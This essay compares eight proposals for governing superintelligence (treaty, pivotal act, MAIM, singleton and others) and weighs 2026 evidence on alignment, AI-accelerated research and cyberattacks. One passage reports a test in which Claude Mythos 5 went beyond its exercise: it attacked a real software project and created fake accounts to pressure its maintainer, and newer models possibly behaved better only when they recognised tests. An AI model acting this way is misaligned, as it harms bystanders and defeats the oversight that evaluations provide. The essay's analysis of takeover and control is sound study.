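The treaty and the pivotal act differ on arms races. The treaty would end the race to superintelligence for everyone at once, while a pivotal act ends it through one competitor's victory. A laboratory that wants to perform a pivotal act therefore has to race.

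Most cells for the suffering-focused proposals are marked "implied" because these proposals oppose arms races, cruel rulers and careless space settlement mainly as causes of suffering. Someone concerned only with suffering would not object to a space race that reliably caused none.

### What "uncontrolled" means

All eight proposals forbid uncontrolled superintelligence only in a loose sense. Bostrom does not include it among his four failures of coordination. However, a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, so it would have to stop an uncontrolled superintelligence that appeared outside it. This rule protects the singleton, and protects people only if the singleton is good.

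Drexler assumes that people will be able to steer even superintelligent AI, though the draft treaty treats this as an unsolved problem. He argues that advanced AI in the right position "can thwart anything". On this view, an uncontrolled superintelligence is one more attacker for the defences to stop. Building one would break no rule, and the defenders might not act until it did something dangerous.

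The treaty goes further than the claim requires, because it bans all superintelligence for now, including any that its makers could control. The pivotal act does less than the claim requires, because it restrains only other people's projects. Whoever carried it out would have strong reasons to keep their own AI under control, but nobody could make them. MAIM targets the full automation of AI research and bids for dominance, whether or not the builders would have kept control of their AI.

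Suffering-focused authors care less about whether people control an AI than about what it does. A cruel dictator's perfectly obedient AI could be worse than an uncontrolled one with no interest in people.

The weakest rule compatible with all eight proposals is probably that nobody may build a superintelligence able to overpower humanity without good reason to believe it will act as its makers intend. Supporters of the treaty could accept this rule as a minimum. A laboratory planning a pivotal act could accept it for its own AI, and the steerable systems Drexler describes would satisfy it.

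But the rule sets no standard for how good the reason must be. Officials in an AI race might accept a 10% risk, which is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit for the first atomic test. The rule also doesn't specify whose intentions count, so it would allow a superintelligence that faithfully served a tyrant.

The rule's largest gap is that it names no judge. If developers can judge their own projects, the rule may change nothing. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, putting the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. They also report that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because he believes it would continue without him. All three could probably sign the rule without slowing down, since each could believe his own company had good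 enough reasons.

Tens of thousands of people signed a stronger statement in late 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Developers would therefore not decide for themselves whether to proceed. The ban conflicts with at least one of the eight proposals, in which a laboratory would carry out a pivotal act without asking the public.

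Every proposal except the pivotal act bans any one party from monopolizing power, so this ban comes closest to being a second shared rule. Supporters of a pivotal act might accept a ban on seizing the world for one's own benefit, but that would restrain very few people, because almost everyone who seizes power says it is for the good of others.

### Direct conflicts

MAIM and pivotal acts are both partly meant to prevent an AI takeover, but states that followed MAIM would sabotage a laboratory preparing a pivotal act because they would see it as seeking a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast their deterrence scheme with proposals that someone should unilaterally do something like "melting all GPUs". The laboratory could reply that its act would make everyone safer, but its rivals could not check this in advance.

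A pivotal act could also attract new competitors. The forum post *Claim* uses a game between two equally capable developers to argue that believable plans for such an act may drive AI races. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a catastrophe is worth −1 to both developers, and each values its own success at 1 and the other's at 0.5. A project that reaches AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one developer is already building AGI, the other can expect 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2 from staying out.

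If the first successful project would immediately shut down the other, the world runs the 20% risk only once, however many developers take part. For a second developer with an even chance of finishing first, joining then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.4, which is better than staying out. If both projects would instead continue to the end, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls to 64%. Joining is then worth 0.64 × 0.75 − 0.36 = 0.12, which is worse than staying out. In this example, a developer has more reason to enter the race if it expects the first to succeed to stop all the others.

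A permanent enforcer conflicts with the rule against lock-in. Bostrom thinks improved surveillance and mind control could make a singleton "perpetually stable". Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes MacAskill's proposal for laws that expire, suggests keeping options open by preventing autocracy and making commitments explicitly temporary, among other ways. A singleton that held free elections but never allowed a vote on its own existence would still not be explicitly temporary. The draft treaty is less rigid because, according to MIRI, its members would hold a review conference every three years. But a conference could not lift the ban if the United States or China objected.

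Drexler's defences depend on the kind of AI that the treaty forbids. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, will favour attack. Even where defence wins eventually, attackers may have a head start. For example, AI may become able to break into power grids before anyone has used it to repair their software. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one catastrophic technology will be too hard to defend against.

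If the treaty's supporters are right, Drexler's approach allows that technology to be developed, but if they are wrong, the treaty delays defences that could have made a ban unnecessary. The two sides could still agree on some work, because the treaty's technical body can approve exceptions for activities it considers safe. A specialized AI that wrote secure software might qualify, but a general system able to redesign a country's whole defence would not.

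Protecting digital minds leads to another conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want to postpone decisions about AI rights, partly because rights may be impossible to withdraw. MacAskill and Moorhouse share their worry that AIs with votes could soon outnumber people, but want sentient systems to be able to refuse tasks for good reasons. An AI could have that protection without a vote, but the protection would still be hard to combine with the duty of loyalty that Hendrycks and colleagues would impose on AI agents.

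MAIM and the suffering-focused proposals conflict over threats less than they seem to. MAIM relies on threats to disable a rival's computers, while suffering-focused authors worry mainly about threats to create suffering. This distinction holds at least until MAIM's threats extend to targets outside the AI project.

### Four test cases

The table gives the likely response to four invented cases. "Silent" means that the proposal has no rule that clearly applies.

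| Proposal | Secret project with an aligned superintelligence | State that buries its data centres | Firm that sends self-replicating probes to claim other stars | Majority that fixes its values forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Stop | Stop if the singleton can't reach them | Stop | Allow |
| Pivotal act | Allow if it is the first, otherwise stop | Stop if they could train an AGI | Stop if the probes carry an AGI | Allow |
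| Draft treaty | Stop | Allow if open to inspection | Stop if the probes carry large chip clusters | Silent |
| MAIM | Stop | Stop | Silent | Silent within one country |
| Defensive stability | Allow unless it seeks domination | Allow if open to inspection | Stop if inspectors can't follow | Allow within one country |
| Existential security | Allow, but no irreversible use | Silent | Stop for now | Stop |
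| Forethought's inventory | Allow, but no seizure of power | Silent | Stop until there is international agreement | Stop |
| Suffering-focused | Depends on its goals and owners | Silent | Stop unless there are safeguards against suffering | Depends on the values |

In the first case, a company has secretly built a superintelligence that does exactly what its makers want. The draft treaty would still prohibit the system, because it defines superintelligence by whether it could destroy humanity, whatever its goals. Under MAIM, good control could make the project more alarming, since a rival that controls its AI can use it to dominate others. Ord and Forethought would be more concerned with what the company did next. Neither would have much reason to object if the company asked its AI for a cancer drug, but both would if it tried to take over a government.

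Supporters of a pivotal act would judge a company that built superintelligence by whether it was first. They might welcome the first company and want to shut down a second that succeeded a week later, even if the second had been more careful. The proposals that would stop any such company might act too late, because a finished superintelligence might be able to defend itself by the time inspectors or spies found it. Their rule would have to take effect while the company was still buying chips and hiring staff.

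MAIM differs from nearly all the other proposals on buried data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a rumour of fortification could make rivals fear a bid for dominance. They estimate that burying a leading project could bring its total cost to several hundred billion dollars, a sum few states could spend casually.

The draft treaty doesn't prohibit building underground, but it requires the state to declare the site and let inspectors in. One suggested standard is that inspectors can reach the site within 12 hours from an international airport. A bunker could meet that standard and still defeat part of the treaty's purpose, because Scher and colleagues want chips in a few known places partly so that other countries can disable them if necessary. Undeclared bunkers would be a clearer violation, but the draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so a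 government with more than 20 suspicious sites could expect some to go uninspected that year.

Drexler would probably want to know what a bunker contained. A bunker looks defensive because it doesn't threaten anyone's territory, but it could protect a factory for offensive weapons just as well as a hospital's computers. If inspectors could confirm that it held only the hospital's computers, his approach would allow it, but MAIM might still forbid it.

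Late enforcement would be least useful against the probes. A year after launch, a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light would be almost one light year away, and a pursuer travelling at 99.9% would then need about 110 years to catch it. Any rule would therefore have to stop the launch. Only Bostrom, the supporters of a long reflection, Forethought and some suffering-focused authors have written with such launches in mind.

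The other proposals would stop the firm only by accident. Under the draft treaty, the technical body would have to approve moving the AI chips and could refuse to let a large cluster leave its monitored facility, but a probe that needed only a few chips might escape that rule. Drexler's inspectors would have reason to object to a self-replicating factory that flew out of their reach, but if they were satisfied that it carried no weapons, they would have no further grounds to stop it. The firm could then claim a star without breaking any rule in the treaty, MAIM or Drexler's plan.

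In the last case, 80% of the world's adults approve a constitution that AI enforcers will uphold forever. The vote is free and nobody is harmed. A democratic singleton could accept the result, and Goertzel's Nanny would have little reason to resist it until it had to hand over power. But at today's rate of about 130 million births a year, 1.3 trillion people would be born over the next 10,000 years. Those who approved the constitution would be less than half a percent of the people bound by it.

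Ord would ask whether humanity was confident enough of its aims, but a large majority can be confident and still be wrong. Ord's and Forethought's objections would apply even to values that most people now consider excellent. A suffering-focused voter might reject these objections if the constitution permanently banned torture and the creation of minds in agony.

A permanent ban on fixing values would also need an enforcer that could stop a majority from fixing them. If the enforcer could overrule 80% of the world today, it would need the same power over every later majority that tried again. The ban would therefore fix at least one value, and no majority could be able to remove its enforcer.

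## Why the lists differ

An enforcer that could overrule every future majority might still be worth creating if it prevented a catastrophe that was likely and terrible enough. Supporters of the eight proposals disagree about how likely each catastrophe is and how terrible it would be. Evidence can change their estimates of likelihood, and some useful evidence appeared in 2026, but it cannot settle how much distant generations matter or how much freedom to give up for safety.

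### A rule for adding a ban

A rough rule keeps these questions apart. Add a ban to the list if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C* + *A*

Here *p* is the chance of the catastrophe without the ban, *s* is the share of that chance the ban would remove, and *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens. On the other side, *C* is what people give up by obeying the ban, and *A* is the expected harm if someone abuses the power to enforce it.

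Two people with identical values can disagree about banning superintelligence if they disagree about the chance of an AI takeover. In an example with invented numbers, a ban would remove 60% of the takeover risk, and a takeover would cause a loss of 1. The ban itself would cause a loss of 0.04 from delayed medicines and slower growth and 0.03 from expected abuse, or 0.07 in total. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 50% gets a benefit of 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.30 and should support the ban. Someone who puts it at 2% gets a benefit of 0.012 and should oppose it.

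The break-even chance is 0.07 ÷ 0.6, or about 12%. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% for a civilization-scale catastrophe spans that figure, so he could favour or oppose this ban depending on which end of his range he took more seriously.

The rule also helps explain why some lists are short. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50%, and there are three possible bans that each remove 60% of whatever risk remains but do as much harm as adding 7 percentage points of risk. The first ban cuts the risk from 50% to 20%, and the second cuts it to 8%, so both are worth having. The third would cut it by only 4.8 points, too little to justify the harm. Someone who trusts the first ban to work therefore has less reason to add others. But some bans work only together. MIRI's limit on training runs would fail within a few years without its limit on research, so the rule has to be applied to them as a pair.

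### How hard alignment is

If alignment is very hard, even a careful laboratory will probably lose control of a superintelligence. Bans on superintelligence, rival AGI projects and some AI research then belong on the list, as MIRI and Yudkowsky argue. If alignment is fairly easy, those bans prevent much less harm, and the ban on monopolizing power becomes more important, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner is more useful to a dictator than one that might turn on him.

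Many people hold a view in between. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that opinions of the company depend largely on this question. Anthropic looks good to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods. Someone who thinks the problems are well beyond those methods sees a grim outlook whichever company leads.

Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that claim for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate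 for confidently ruling out misalignment".

This is reassuring about the models of mid-2026, but it is not evidence that alignment works. If the risk is low because the models are weak, it will rise as they improve unless alignment improves too. The review does not show that alignment is impossible either. It was also fairly light, relying only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways the assessment could be wrong, including that models might hide some of their abilities, recognize tests more often than researchers think, or change suddenly as they get larger.

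A test by the UK AI Security Institute provides more direct evidence of misalignment. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

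When the institute replayed that scenario, the model was no less likely to attack when told that the target was a real and unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. This supports the pessimists' view that an AI can understand what people want without acting on it. Newer Claude models attacked less, which supports the optimists, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less partly because they thought they were being tested. The testers had switched off the usual cyber safeguards and left internet access on, so nine in 43 doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

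Better measurement might narrow the disagreement, but developing it may take a long time. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Until that changes, people who start at 50% and people who start at 2% can read the same results without changing their estimates much.

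### Whether one project can pull ahead

A pivotal act and a strategic monopoly both require one project to get far ahead of the others. If that can happen, the list needs a ban on bids for domination, and the first laboratory to succeed has a chance to stop its rivals. If leads stay small, no laboratory is strong enough for a pivotal act, and a ban on monopoly has less to prevent. Rules that cover many developers then matter more, such as a ban on publishing models that could help someone make a pathogen.

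People who agree that a decisive lead is possible can still choose opposite remedies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries and giving many parties access to the best AI. Someone more worried about misalignment would rather keep the chips in a few places where inspectors can watch them.

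AI has begun to speed up AI research, which is how most authors expect a decisive lead to arise. METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

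How this affects a company's lead depends on how fast its rivals move. Suppose a company is six months ahead. If it doubles its speed and its rivals keep to the old pace, after a year its lead will equal 18 months of progress at that pace. At 1.1 times the old pace, the lead will be only about seven months, and at 2.9 times, nearly 29. But if the rivals have also doubled their speed, they can cover the original six months of progress in three. METR compared Anthropic mainly with its own past, so the doubling does not show that the company is increasing its lead over its rivals.

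Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, people still supervised the work, and leading a task is much less than running a laboratory. In a public exchange that Mowshowitz describes, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the figure among his criticisms of Anthropic, and Amodei put it down to ordinary business. The figure illustrates what MIRI meant by calling the automation of AI research a poor red line, since a rival government would struggle to say whether Anthropic had crossed it at 26%. Anthropic's own early-warning threshold raises the same difficulty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July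 but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed that threshold.

Openly released models are evidence against a lasting lead. As of December 2026, the best of them are some months behind the best commercial models. Ammann observes that companies that publish their models' weights have kept catching up, so leading capabilities do not stay private for long. This makes monopoly less likely but misuse more likely, because an ability that one company guards today may be available to anyone within a year. It also supports Yudkowsky's argument that restraint by the first few developers would not be enough. But the comparison leaves out the stronger models that the leading laboratories have not released, and a gap of a few months could become decisive if AI research became much faster.

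### Whether attack is cheaper than defence

If defence takes few resources, the list needs duties to build defences but few bans. If attack takes far fewer resources than defence, as MIRI expects for at least one catastrophic technology, the list needs bans on research and equipment, and extensive surveillance to enforce them.

Computer security is the field with the most evidence so far. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap open models with software that security professionals had written to test clients' networks. The resulting AI agents search exhaustively, learn from each failure and cost little to run. One of the NCSC's technology chiefs expects AI to help attackers more than defenders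 in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature.

None of the weaknesses the attackers used was new, and the NCSC thinks that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw. Many organizations had neglected defences they could afford, so the attacks are weaker evidence against Drexler and Buterin than they first appear. In terms of the rule, a legal duty to secure networks would remove a large share of the risk at a fairly low cost, whereas a ban on the attacking software would do little, since criminals already have it.

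The longer-term balance is less clear. Earlier in November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was also helping programmers find and fix flaws faster than ever. The team behind Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had repaired more than a thousand in a month. If AI removes flaws faster than programmers create them, software should gradually become safer. But according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models have now solved the UK institute's hardest hacking exercise, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. Good practice protects well against known weaknesses, but less well against those only an AI has found.

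This doesn't settle the question for biology. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine needs months of testing, and then someone has to inject every recipient. A person can therefore consistently oppose bans on hacking tools and want strict control of DNA synthesis, much as Drexler does. The disagreement over attack and defence is a separate disagreement for each technology, and a single answer for all of them will probably be wrong for some.

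### Whether aligned AI can solve the later problems

Someone who expects an aligned superintelligence to settle space law, digital rights and the sharing of wealth can leave all three off the list. The list then needs only bans on catastrophes that would happen before such an AI existed, or that it could not undo. The night-watchman proposal comes close to this view, while Forethought's much longer list depends on rejecting it.

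AI's record in mathematics partly supports the optimists. A system that can prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades might also find a treaty that no diplomat had thought of. But while a computer can check a proof, nobody can check whether a division of the asteroids is fair. Lorica notes the same limitation in METR's study of Anthropic, where much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. An AI could be brilliant at the technical side of a settlement, such as working out which promises inspectors could verify, yet give no better advice than a thoughtful person on what the settlement should achieve.

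Another difficulty is that people have to accept the advice. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations during the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that the government would probably have chosen a very different and riskier course if it had had only 24 hours to decide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes him to show how a faster pace of events might affect decisions. An AI adviser could have written a thorough analysis of the crisis in a minute, but the president and his advisers would still have needed time to read it, argue about it and decide whether to believe it.

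People could avoid the delay of human approval by letting the AI decide. So anyone who removes the later problems from the list on these grounds has to accept either human approval that may come too late or a large transfer of authority to machines. Hendrycks and colleagues treat such a transfer as a danger in itself.

### Whether competition erodes what people value

Most of the prohibitions so far target someone, such as a reckless laboratory, a tyrant or a terrorist. But competition could also ruin the future without anyone intending it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, whether or not the result is bad.

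Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but a given area of land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. They could not have prevented this, because no one could coordinate the whole world. Bostrom's examples of competing uploads and space settlers involve the same competitive pressure.

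Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government that bans practices people dislike but would lose out by giving up alone, strong cooperation among many powers, or such a strong advantage for defence that each community can ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least the chance that all three fail to arise. Suppose each has a 40% chance of arising, given that the ones before it have not. The chance that all three fail is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. To get that below 1%, each condition would need a chance of nearly 79%. Assadi does not endorse any particular figure, but he argues that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future can dismiss the danger.

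The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Ammann summarizes, describes a nearer-term version in which people hand over decisions to AI step by step. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about this. A government that depended on taxes from the most automated companies might prefer not to interfere.

Anyone who finds this convincing will want agreements that limit which decisions people may delegate to AI and how fast digital minds may multiply. These limits would apply to almost everyone, since the danger comes from ordinary competition. They would not belong on the list if competition tends to preserve what people care about. Ammann suggests that it might, because honesty and respect help people cooperate, and groups that cooperate well often beat groups that do not. That is plausible for values that help groups compete, but leisure and the enjoyment of art may not, so they would get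 less protection.

Recent behaviour at Anthropic provides some evidence on both sides. The company dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk, and it has said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei argues that the change was necessary for flexibility and that a company has more influence on the industry from the front. This is close to the theory's prediction that a company will make concessions and have a sensible-sounding reason for each. But Amodei also points to choices that cost the company money, including strict filters on biological questions and a delay to one of its models, so competition had not removed its ability to make such choices. This evidence covers only a year at one rich company, and we cannot tell from it whether such choices would survive decades of harder competition.

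Assadi gives two reasons why modern life may make competition look weaker than it is. Most people in rich countries live far above subsistence, so their societies can tolerate inefficient practices, such as restricting nuclear power even where coal does more harm. Technology also changes so quickly that the most competitive way of life at one stage has little time to spread before the next begins. If growth eventually slowed, both protections against competition would weaken.

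Trying to stop the erosion of values may do more harm than the erosion itself. A world government able to ban any competitive practice would have an enormous mandate, and Assadi accepts that the erosion may be impossible to stop, or that trying to stop it may create serious risks. He also notes that AGI enforcers could help humanity choose its future but could just as easily lock in a mistake.

### How far an enforcer can be trusted

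In the superintelligence ban example, the expected harm from abuse was only 0.03. Suppose that means a 3% chance that the enforcer becomes a tyranny as bad as an AI takeover. If the chance of a takeover is 50%, the ban remains worthwhile until the chance of tyranny reaches 26%, above which even someone terrified of AI should reject it.

People who have little trust in the enforcer leave out the bans that need the most intrusive enforcement, such as Goertzel's prohibition on any technology that might threaten his AI Nanny. They add bans on monopolies of power, secret control of AI systems and permanent mandates. MacAskill and Buterin tend towards this kind of list. People who trust the enforcer more, or everyone else less, can accept a longer list of acts for it to stop.

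The closest current equivalent to an AI inspectorate is a small group of outside evaluators with no power to stop anything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review of its claims about misalignment, but it did not do so or redact anything. Under the new arrangement, it cannot veto METR's reports but can still require redactions.

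Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster, which is a respectable reason but hard to check. The public therefore has to trust METR's conclusions about evidence it cannot see. MIRI's treaty inspectors would face the same conflict between verification and secrecy on a larger scale, because the details that prove a laboratory is obeying the rules may also be the ones its rivals most want. Drexler's sealed computers are meant to address this problem, but they need an agreed list of what to look for, and Cotra complains that nobody yet has one for the risk of losing control.

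Honest enforcers also make mistakes. The UK institute that tested Claude Mythos 5 is a public body with good intentions and considerable expertise, and its job is to make AI safer. Internet access was standard in its cyber tests at the time, a practice it has since changed, and the people affected had not agreed to take part. This error was small compared with a mistaken air strike under MIRI's Article XII.

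Neither episode reveals much about what a world authority would do, because neither METR nor the institute has police or military powers. History would be better evidence, especially the history of emergency powers, since the treaty, Goertzel's Nanny and a pivotal act all depend on somebody giving up extraordinary powers when the danger has passed.

### What evidence cannot settle

A disagreement is about values rather than facts if it would survive both sides accepting the same probabilities. MIRI and Drexler would probably agree on a good deal if they agreed about how hard it is to align AI and defend against it. Tomasik and someone who wants a galaxy full of happy people could agree exactly on how much suffering space settlement would bring and still disagree about whether it was worth it.

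Concern for the far future is the simplest example of a value that changes the list. The person who put the chance of an AI takeover at 2% and opposed the ban set the loss at 1 because she was thinking mainly of people alive today. Suppose she reads Ord, decides that later generations matter as well, and raises the loss to 10. The benefit becomes 0.02 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.12, which is more than 0.07, so she now supports the ban, even though her estimate of the chance of a takeover hasn't changed. Somebody who kept the loss at 1 but put the chance at 20% would also get 0.12, and their lists would look identical.

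Giving extra weight to suffering also raises the loss, but only for catastrophes that involve a lot of it, so it strengthens a ban on creating minds in agony much more than a ban on a plague that kills everyone quickly. Giving more weight to freedom affects the other side of the rule by raising the harm attributed to obeying the ban. If somebody considers permanent monitoring of researchers a grave wrong and rates that harm at 0.40 instead of 0.04, the ban fails even with a 50% chance of takeover.

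| View | Chance of takeover | Loss | Benefit of the ban | Cost plus abuse | Add the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a takeover | 50% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Doubts a takeover | 2% | 1 | 0.012 | 0.07 | No |
| Doubts it but cares more about the future | 2% | 10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | Yes |
| The same, but abuse could be permanent | 2% | 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 | No |
| Expects a takeover but puts freedom first | 50% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.43 | No |

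Some disagreements that look moral may turn out to be factual, a possibility Assadi also considers. Two people who argue about whether AI systems deserve rights may both think that anything able to suffer deserves protection, and differ only about whether the systems can suffer. Better science could resolve their disagreement, but not if one of them thought that only human beings count.

The fourth row of the table shows that concern for the far future does not always favour stricter bans. In the third row, any abuse ends within a generation and does little harm to later people. If the enforcer could instead rule forever, its tyranny would harm those people as well, and a 3% chance of it would mean an expected loss of 0.30. Raising the loss to 100 or 1,000 would not justify the ban, because the ban removes a 1.2% chance of permanent ruin and adds a 3% chance of another kind. The ban would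 be justified if there were a reliable way to remove the enforcer.
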